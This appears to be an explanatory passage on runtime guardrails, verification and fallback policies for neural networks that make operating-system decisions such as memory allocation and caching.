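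The memory guardrail is an action check that needs no bound on the network, and it can block a bad allocation before it takes effect. The waiting-time guardrail, like the alarm on the overflowing water tank, detects a problem only after it has happened. Late detection may be acceptable when the problem is a slow computer, but not when the system controls a car.

Operating systems can usually fall back on their hand-written policies, which can often take over immediately. These policies do not always perform well. Saxena and colleagues cite cases in which a conventional operating system took up to 500 milliseconds to allocate a large block of memory. Retraining is slower than switching to a hand-written policy, and it needs protection because a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

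Saxena and colleagues note that designers can instead train networks that provably satisfy a property, but that this often requires a model of the operating system. Such models are hard to build and only approximate the real system, so designers would still need runtime monitoring.

For a small network, a verifier could do part of this work. One proposed guardrail checks that similar inputs lead to similar decisions. A proved limit on how fast the output can change would establish this in advance for the whole verified region. Another guardrail checks that a network managing a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, does better than discarding items at random. No bound on the network's output can prove this, because the result depends on which data other programs request next.
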